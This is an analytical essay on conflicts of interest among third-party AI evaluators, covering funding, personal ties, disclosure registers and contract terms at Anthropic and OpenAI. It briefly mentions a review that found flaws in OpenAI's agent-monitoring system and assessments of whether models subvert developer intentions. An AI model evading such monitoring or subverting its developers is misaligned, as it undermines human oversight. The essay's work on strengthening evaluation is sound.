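Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each. Anthropic hasn't said how much of its share will be fees for Accenture. Even if all of it were, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which was roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

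On this measure, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic. But Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, would also have passed this test. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The partners who handled Enron had far more at stake than the firm did, because Enron was so important to their Houston office.

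Under the accountants' code, firms should consider how much a single office or partner relies on a client. For Accenture, that means looking at Faculty, which leads the evaluation. Faculty had a few hundred employees when Accenture agreed to buy it, so $200 million a year could easily be the largest part of its income. A checker should calculate the ratio for both Faculty and Accenture, and ask whether the pay of Faculty's managers depends on keeping the contract.

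Accenture's other business is a more serious problem. Channel Dive lists Accenture among several large consulting and technology-services firms that formed alliances with Anthropic in the last three months of 2025. The two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. A harsh report on Claude's safety would make that service harder to sell, so Accenture would have a reason to be lenient even if it evaluated Claude for free.

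Accenture almost certainly fails the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. It would also have trouble meeting the rules for financial auditors. The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars an accounting firm from any direct business relationship with an audit client, except to supply professional services or buy the client's products in the ordinary way. An alliance to sell the client's product fits neither exception.

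Accenture has some protection against pressure from Anthropic. Its agreement isn't exclusive, and it will work for other developers in similar roles, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It also has a large reputation to protect. But its $1 billion investment will pay off only if developers keep buying evaluations, and other developers will learn what to expect from its work with Anthropic. Accenture may be a competent outside evaluator, but it isn't an independent third party while its alliance with Anthropic lasts. Readers of its reports should at least know how much it earns from work with Claude.

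### The Gujarat experiment

Most evidence about auditors who depend on their clients comes from scandals, so it is hard to tell what better rules would have changed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested new rules directly, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements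 at a typical plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
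- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants reported that 93% were within the legal limit for one air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings, and many of the false figures were just under the limit.

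The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment because the regulator seldom cut off a plant's power unless its readings were many times the limit. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated reduction, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations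 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They doubt that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones.

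### What carries over to AI

Taking no fees removes only part of a developer's influence over an evaluator. Donors pay METR, for example, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to give it access. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that certification and rotation do little while companies choose and pay their auditors, because Gujarat already had both. California's register of auditors may have the same weakness.

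Other parts of the experiment transfer less well to AI evaluation. A college could repeat a pollution reading within days and treat the difference as the auditor's error. A second team could also repeat some AI tests, as long as it had the same version of the model and the same settings. But nobody can measure the error in a judgement such as "this company's safeguards are adequate" by repeating it. For such judgements, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward evaluators for thinking alike.

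Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and each has its own speciality. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, so terms of two or three years make sense in AI.

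The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. A developer that gets a truthful but damaging report under a voluntary scheme may suffer only embarrassment. Changing who pays could therefore make AI evaluations more honest without making AI systems safer, unless a government, an insurer or a large customer acts on the findings.

### Comparing the remedies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most developed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and reassign them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

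The proposal's great strength is that the company under evaluation neither pays nor chooses the evaluator. Its weakness is how the fund would be managed. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to start the fund and recruit its first contributors. If those developers then appointed the fund's board, they would jointly control who gets paid and chosen, even though no single developer would. Allowing people from AI companies to advise the board but not vote on it would solve most of this problem.

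The fund might also be too small. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that their formula would raise between $10 million and $50 million from each company. That was a reasonable amount for occasional assessments in 2025, but Anthropic's plans with Accenture imply spending at least four times the upper figure each year. The formula would need a higher percentage to pay for embedded evaluators.

Governments pay for some evaluation through public institutes and grants to groups such as METR. An evaluator funded by taxes doesn't depend on the developer for money, but a new minister can cut its budget or change what it looks for.

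Paying through a government agency doesn't help if companies can choose the agency. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could leave its supervision by changing their type of licence. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, which would have been within the accountants' 15% limit for an audit firm. Senate investigators later found that the agency's examiners had recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank over several years, but the agency did little about them. The bank collapsed in 2008.

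Random assignment most directly addresses evaluators' fear of not being invited back, but it works only if qualified evaluators want the work. In England, a central body appoints auditors for nearly all local authorities and sets their fees. Only about 1% of authorities received an audit opinion on their 2022–23 accounts by the deadline, partly because too few firms had the staff for the work or wanted it. In Gujarat, by contrast, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use, because the pay was good. An AI scheme with only three suitable evaluators could still remove any with a disqualifying conflict and draw lots among the rest.

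Multi-year funding is the easiest remedy to adopt now. A developer or donor promises an evaluator a fixed sum for, say, three years and gives up the right to withdraw it because of a report. The commitments of about $71 million that METR has received serve much the same purpose if the donors can't cancel them. The protection weakens near the end of the term, when the evaluator starts hoping for renewal. The payer can avoid this by deciding on renewal before the final report or by making the term non-renewable.

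A consortium's rules could combine these remedies on a small scale. Member companies would pay into a pool in proportion to their spending on AI, and a board on which developers have no vote would draw an evaluator from an approved list for a single three-year term. A second evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the repeatable tests. Until such a scheme exists, a company that wants to show good faith can let an outside body choose its evaluator, even if the company still pays for the evaluation.

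## Checking personal ties and disclosing affiliations

An evaluator may send a team whose leader hopes for a job at the company being evaluated, even when an outside body chooses the evaluator and pays it from a pooled fund. A checker therefore needs the names of the people who run the tests and write the conclusions, as well as the organisations that sign the contracts. The ties to look for are past, present and prospective jobs, consulting, shares, family and friendships, including those formed by sharing an office.

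### Past jobs and consulting

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators with past ties to OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised the company on the risks of persuasion by AI, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, its own report on the model's abilities and risks. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

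Bak-Coleman found both men's past jobs on their personal websites, so neither man hid his. METR's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention Cunningham's old job.

Hewitt's case is harder to judge than Cunningham's, because Hewitt contributed to OpenAI's account of a model and then helped to evaluate the same model. The two pieces of work covered different subjects, persuasion and mental health, so he wasn't quite evaluating his own work. Cunningham is an economist, and his old job probably had less to do with what METR assessed.

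A former employee may still own shares in the company or have promised not to criticise it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such a promise or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released most former employees from the promise. A checker should still ask former employees of any developer what they signed when they left.

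Former employees don't always favour their old employer. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, as an example of the revolving door. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, but in 2025 he organised an open letter against its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, so his old job evidently didn't make him lenient. After OpenAI, he ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR, another Forum member. A disclosure form that covered only AI companies would leave out that link.

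### Look-back and cooling-off periods

A look-back period is how far into the past a tie must be disclosed. In other fields, these periods and the cooling-off periods for people who change sides last between one and four years.

| Rule | Tie | Period |
|---|---|---|
| PNAS, for authors | Competing interests before submission | 48 months |
| Medical journal editors' disclosure form | Most payments and other ties before submission | 36 months |
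| US federal ethics rules | An official's former employer or client | 1 year |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor's staff who held a responsible job at the company | 12 months |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Member of an audit team who goes to oversee the client's financial reporting | 1 year |
| EU Audit Directive | Lead auditor who joins the management of a listed company or bank | 2 years |
| US banking law | Senior examiner who takes paid work from the bank | 1 year |

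Under Rule 2-01, people who move from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period during which they worked for the client. The rule sets no fixed number of months. Someone who left in March 2026 can't help audit the 2026 accounts but can work on those for 2027. The equivalent rule for AI would bar people from evaluating any model or safeguard they worked on, however long ago. That rule would probably have kept Hewitt from working on the GPT-4o evaluation, whereas a 12-month limit might not have.

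OpenAI's four assessors appear to have no common look-back period for past jobs. One of them, Apollo Research, has published part of its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The policy excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but doesn't specify how many months back a past job counts.

Until the assessors agree on a period, a checker can ask about ties from the past 48 months, since answering for a longer period takes almost no extra effort. Excluding people from an assessment is more disruptive, and a 12-month exclusion is enough for most former employees.

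A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from joining the developer for a set time after the assessment, is harder to get accepted. Evaluation organizations already compete with developers for staff, and the ban makes their jobs less attractive. Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, so a 12-month ban would last three times as long as their work there. The ban could reasonably apply only to people who wrote or approved the conclusions, not to the engineers who set up the tests.

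### The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

The best-documented case of an evaluator's prospective job is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. As Bak-Coleman complains, the checklist recorded "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

Few outsiders would have known about the talks if METR hadn't disclosed them. METR's published policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest.

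Anthropic's public comments on the assessment came from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions. He was defending the review as a whole, not responding to the complaint about job talks. His assurance also covers only Anthropic's conduct, and an evaluator may want to impress a future employer even if the company does not interfere.

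METR contradicted Anthropic's own risk report, so there is no obvious sign that the talks softened the assessment. But bias could affect a single sentence or the choice of what to investigate, and no outsider could detect it.

Other professions require more than disclosure when people seek jobs with organisations their work affects. A US federal official who is looking for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. Under the international accountants' code, members of an audit team must tell their firm when they start job talks with a client, and the firm then considers taking them off the team. METR would have done better to remove the evaluator from any work on the conclusions once the job talks began. If it was too late to find a replacement, a colleague with no prospect of a job at the company could have checked that person's judgements. A disclosure of job talks is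 most useful when it gives their dates and the parts of the assessment that the person worked on.

### Shares and family

Apollo Research's rule on financial interests handles individual shareholdings well. It would clearly cover an employee who owned OpenAI shares, and it should also cover one with an offer that included them. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and a checker should ask whether that applies to each team member as well as to the organisation. The question matters more since November, because anyone can now buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq.

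The funder Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but exempts index funds and mutual funds. A trading ban stops people from profiting from inside information, but someone who already owns shares can keep them and gain from a lenient report. Evaluators therefore also need a ban on holding shares in the companies they evaluate.

The exemption for funds is sensible. If an evaluator has $200,000 in an index fund that is 2% Anthropic shares, a 5% rise in Anthropic's share price is worth $200 to them. The same rise is worth $100,000 to a former employee with $2 million of Anthropic shares.

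Rules on family ties have to define which relatives count. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020), the policy of a US defence research centre, states that there may be an appearance of conflict if an employee knows that a decision is likely to affect the finances of someone in the household or someone with whom the employee has a "covered relationship", and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality. In federal ethics rules, covered relationships include close relatives, the employers of a spouse or parent, and anyone the official worked for in the past year.

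This test would identify the sister in Bak-Coleman's fable, who owns the company her brother is evaluating, but not a close friend who designed the safeguards under review and had no financial stake.

### Friendships and shared offices

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). METR added that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

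SE Gyges published the essay on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. The essay answers the question in its title with "No". It praises METR's candour but argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw.

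The comparison with accountants is accurate, at least for serious relationships. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases about personal ties. One partner had been in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Another had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and the two had run up more than $100,000 in travel and entertainment expenses.

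But those cases involved particular people working on particular audits. METR's statement is about its staff in general, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone with a close friend at Anthropic worked on an Anthropic assessment. If someone did, METR should not have let that person help reach the conclusions. If nobody did, friendships elsewhere in the organisation are a weaker reason for distrust, and SE Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR as a whole should withdraw.

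A shared office affects everyone in it, so removing one person doesn't help. People who eat lunch together find it awkward to criticise each other, and they may come to share assumptions about which risks matter. An evaluator can move the team assessing a company to another building during the assessment. At a minimum, it should disclose which developers' staff share its offices.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

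METR uses its appearance test to decide which of these ties matter. Under this test, METR considers how a reasonable outsider would react to a full written account of the ties and of what the person contributed to the assessment.

Writing the details down prevents people from dismissing a tie with a vague phrase such as "some contact with the company". Including the person's contribution lets METR distinguish between people in job talks who judged the evidence and those who formatted the charts. Most readers would care about the job talks in the first case, but many wouldn't in the second. The test also covers friendships, which Lincoln Laboratory's test covers only if money is involved.

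The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think, and people who all have friends at AI companies may think such friendships too ordinary to bother anyone. METR could easily improve on this by showing the written details, without names, to three people from outside the field and asking whether the tie would concern them. If the answer is yes, someone still has to decide whether to publish the tie or remove the person, which depends partly on what disclosure can achieve.

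### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure sometimes makes the problem worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in several jars. Each guesser saw the jars briefly from a distance and received advice from another volunteer who had a better look. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their guesser was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned about it.

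The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel they can exaggerate with a clear conscience once the other person has had a warning. They may also exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice. The same researchers found a similar pattern in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), in which volunteers estimated house prices instead of the value of coins.

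Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the conditions. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let the people receiving advice punish their advisers, and disclosure combined with that threat made the advice less biased. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. Advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them so that they would have nothing to disclose.

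AI evaluators sign their reports and hope to publish more of them, so they could lose their reputation if they exaggerate. The volunteers who gave advice in the 2005 jar experiment didn't face that risk, so their behavior is a poor guide to what evaluators would do. Readers of an evaluation, however, have a harder task than the guessers did. A guesser could at least subtract a few dollars from the advice, but nobody knows how much to discount a sentence like "the safeguards are adequate" because one of its writers was in job talks.

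The experiments suggest that people should have to disclose their ties before they join an assessment, while they can still end talks, sell shares or let someone else do the work. Disclosure in the final report comes too late for that.

### Ties that require withdrawal

People who can influence the findings should withdraw if they, or someone close to them, stand to gain or lose from those findings. People should also withdraw from judging their own past work. Disclosure is enough for most other ties.

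| Tie | What to do |
|---|---|
| Current job or consulting for the company or a competitor | Withdraw |
| Job offer or job talks | Withdraw, unless the talks ended before the assessment began |
| Job at the company that ended in the past 12 months | Withdraw |
| Job or consulting that ended one to four years ago | Disclose |
| Work on the model or safeguard under assessment | Withdraw, with no time limit |
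| Shares or options in the company or a competitor | Sell before starting, or withdraw |
| Index fund that includes the company | Nothing |
| Partner, parent, child or sibling with a large stake or a senior job at the company | Withdraw |
| Romantic relationship or close friendship with someone whose work is under assessment | Withdraw |
| Other relatives or friends at the company | Disclose |
| Premises shared with the company's staff | Disclose, for the whole organisation |

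The 12-month line is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who left 13 months ago after a decade at the company probably has stronger ties than someone who left last month after a summer job. An evaluator should be free to remove people when the table requires only disclosure, but not to keep people when it requires removal.

A former employee who withdraws from reaching conclusions about a company can still explain how its systems work, just as heart-guideline panel members with conflicts of interest may join a discussion without voting. This lets the team use much of the person's knowledge, which matters in a field with so few experts. If nobody else on the team has the expertise to reach a conclusion, an evaluator from another organisation should review it before publication.

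### Building a register of affiliations

A register keeps these disclosures in one place, so that a checker doesn't have to search personal websites. The evaluator's directors should file an entry, as should everyone who runs tests, writes conclusions, supervises the work or approves the report. The form should cover ties to AI companies, other participants and major funders. It should end with an open question, because no list of fields is complete. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) has a suitably broad definition, covering any situation in which "financial or other personal considerations" could compromise a researcher's judgement.

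Someone who neither works on the assessment nor manages it should check the entries in the register. In a consortium, this could be a small secretariat. The secretariat can compare the entries with public profiles and old author lists, but those won't reveal discussions about a job. The evaluated company knows whom it is recruiting, so it should give the secretariat a confidential list of everyone on the team whom it has employed, paid or approached about a job in the past four years. Any name on that list that is missing from the register needs an explanation.

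American rules for publicly funded health research require researchers to disclose their financial interests at least once a year and report new ones within 30 days. Thirty days is too long for discussions about a job, which an evaluator should report before the second conversation. Everyone should also confirm their entry in the register on the day they sign the report. The register should keep old versions so that readers can see what people disclosed and when.

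The same rules require a retrospective review if a researcher failed to disclose a significant interest on time. The institution has 120 days to find out whether the interest biased the research. An AI evaluator could hold a similar review after any false entry. A colleague without the tie would redo the person's judgements, and the evaluator would attach a dated correction to the report. That is enough for an honest mistake, but someone who lied should leave the assessment and stay off others for several years. The consortium should suspend an evaluator that knew about the lie.

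Some details in the register should stay private, so the secretariat can hold the full version and publish a summary. Readers need to know that an evaluator withdrew because of a close relationship with a company employee, but not who the two people were or whether they were dating.

Suppose Larkspur hires Fenwick, the invented testing firm, to test a new model in early 2028. The head of Fenwick's test team, here called Ines Morrow, left Larkspur six months before. A second firm, Brackwater, is testing the same model. Morrow's entry might look like this:

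| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Ines Morrow, head of Fenwick's test team |
| Assessment | Larkspur's new model, 10 January to 31 March 2028 |
| Jobs and consulting, past 48 months | Manager of pre-release testing at Larkspur, April 2024 to 9 July 2027 |
| Promises to former employers | Confidentiality; no promise to avoid criticism |
| Job offers and talks | None |
| Shares and other money | Sold her last Larkspur shares on 2 August 2027; no options or deferred pay |
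| Family and close friends | Sister works in Larkspur's payroll office |
| Other participants and funders | Unpaid adviser to Brackwater since 2026 |
| Anything else | Designed some of the tests that Larkspur still uses |
| Evidence | Letter from Larkspur confirming dates; broker's statement |
| Decision | May explain Larkspur's systems; takes no part in the conclusions. Her deputy leads. |
| Decided by | Secretariat, 14 December 2027 |
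| Public summary | "The head of the test team withdrew because she recently worked for Larkspur." |
| Last confirmed | 31 March 2028 |

Morrow has to withdraw because of her old job and her role in designing Larkspur's tests. Her sister's job alone wouldn't require it. Her advice to Brackwater doesn't make her less independent of Larkspur, but anyone who wants to treat Fenwick and Brackwater as independent of each other should know about it. The public summary should therefore mention Brackwater in a second sentence. Drafters often leave out such ties because they are thinking only about the company.

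### FrontierMath's late disclosure

Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows why the date of a disclosure matters. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't mention this in its paper until a revision on 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

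Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded to complaints on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the work, and it hadn't named OpenAI. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training its models on them.

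Epoch then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), which disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could compare scores, as SecureBio does with its private tasks.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers who had just learned about the funding had good reason to want Epoch's own figure.

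The repair was good, and the withheld solutions did more for the benchmark's credibility than the apology did. A register would have required Epoch to record OpenAI's funding before recruiting any mathematicians, but the contract would have prevented this. Some contributors later said they might not have taken part if they had known about OpenAI's role, but OpenAI already owned their problems by then. An evaluator should therefore refuse any contract that stops it from naming a funder.

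## Checking the terms of access and publication

Epoch's contract with OpenAI delayed one disclosure, but a company can also use a contract to restrict what an evaluator examines, whom it interviews and what it publishes. An evaluator can therefore lack independence even if it passes every check on ownership, money and personal ties.

Suppose Larkspur relies on ten safeguards and knows that two of them are weak. It invites a charity with no ties to it to examine three. If the charity picks the three at random, it has a 53% chance of including at least one weak safeguard. If Larkspur picks them, it can leave out both weak ones. The charity will then honestly report that all three work, and nothing in its accounts or its staff's disclosures will reveal the problem.

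### Seven questions about the contract

The contract itself is the best evidence. If it is confidential, a checker can ask for a signed summary that answers these questions:

1. Who chose the scope, and can the company narrow it after the work begins?
2. Can the company reject members of the evaluator's team, and on what grounds?
3. Who decides whether the evaluator gets more access when it asks?
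4. Who chooses the employees it interviews, and may it publish what they say?
5. What may the company redact, and may the evaluator tell readers about the redactions?
6. How long can the company delay the report?
7. Who can end the engagement early, and what may the evaluator publish if that happens?

The scope of an assessment can shrink after it begins. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this; otherwise, readers would have had no reason to notice that the question was still open.

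According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including one that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions. Fixed claims give readers something definite to check, but a problem outside all four could go unexamined.

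Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each person who works on its premises for Transluce, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But a company could also reject a known critic and cite security as the reason. The evaluator should get the reason for each rejection in writing and be free to publish the number of rejections.

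Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This is a good arrangement for both sides, because OpenAI can protect its secrets, but any refusal will be made public.

A checker should also look at what kind of access the evaluator had. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR describing its "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Its access was deep for studying how fast the company was progressing, but would have been inadequate for testing whether those models were dangerous.

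Apollo Research may interview OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Requiring confirmation is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. The list is harder to defend, because employees who aren't on it can report a problem only with their employer's knowledge, and many will keep quiet.

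Transluce must send OpenAI its report before publication but doesn't say how long OpenAI may take to read it. Even a short delay can matter. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. A two-week delay would have moved publication to the day Anthropic listed its shares, too late for investors deciding whether to buy at the offer price. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for a time limit on redactions, and 30 days should be enough for a company to read a report.

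A company needs to be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets, but it should have to give a reason, and the evaluator should be able to publish whatever it has found by then. A company can silence an evaluator by ending an engagement early or by declining to start the next one. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. OpenAI may therefore have read the pilot's report before it commits to the fuller assessment.

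### Redaction rights

Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a company with the right to redact "non-public information" can remove almost all of the evaluator's evidence, even if it has no control over the conclusions. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.

It also matters whether information is published if the company does nothing. Before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, so this information stayed secret unless a company agreed to release it. An ordinary redaction right is better for readers, because the evaluator can publish information unless the company objects.

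The worst terms prevent evaluators from mentioning redactions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that they could not independently disclose those redactions. The summary, published on 22 October, said that they had found several flaws and that OpenAI reported fixing all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes. Readers can't tell whether the summary left out something important, although both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

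Apollo Research's terms are better. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is hard to enforce by itself, because an embarrassing fact is often confidential too. But Apollo Research may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so a company that abused its right to request them would risk a public complaint.

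Evaluators can also show how a report changed after the company responded. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can compare the two and judge whether METR corrected a mistake or gave in to the company.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, only the first needs the company's approval to publish. That rule can mislead readers even if every first-tier evaluator is honest. Suppose ten of them each review one topic and three reach unfavourable conclusions. If Anthropic approved only the favourable reports, the public would see seven reviews, all positive. Medical researchers address the same problem by registering trials before they start, so others can notice if results never appear. Anthropic could likewise announce each first-tier review when it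 begins. SecureBio's review is already public knowledge, so people would notice if its findings never came out. SecureBio doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports, but that policy doesn't help if Anthropic blocks the whole report.

METR's embedded team is in the third tier, so it can publish without approval. But a tier applies to one engagement, and METR had at least three with Anthropic that autumn. A checker who assumed that the third-tier terms applied to all of them would be wrong about two reports. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, and it could redact any non-public information from the assessment of 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in the post quoted by ETV Bharat that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme.

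### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares METR's embedded work at Anthropic, which began in October 2026, with the four programmes that OpenAI announced in November. Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. The entries on payment to METR are based on METR's *Featured Research*. "Ask" marks a point that a checker should raise with the evaluator.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
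|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but receives tokens | Ask | Ask | None, but receives tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff approval | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | OpenAI approves each embedded person |
| Employee interviews | Ask | Pre-approved list; others only after involving OpenAI | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
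| Publication on unreleased models | Ask | Has access to some; ask what it may publish | Will publish some findings; ask whether they cover unreleased models | Ask | None on internal-only models |
| Route for disputes | May challenge redactions in public | May say that OpenAI refused to confirm information; ask about appeals | Ask | Ask | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; may also go to the committee directly |

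Transluce's column contains the most restrictions partly because Transluce disclosed the most. An evaluator that has published nothing about its terms may have accepted worse ones, so a checker shouldn't rank the five arrangements by counting the restrictions in each column.

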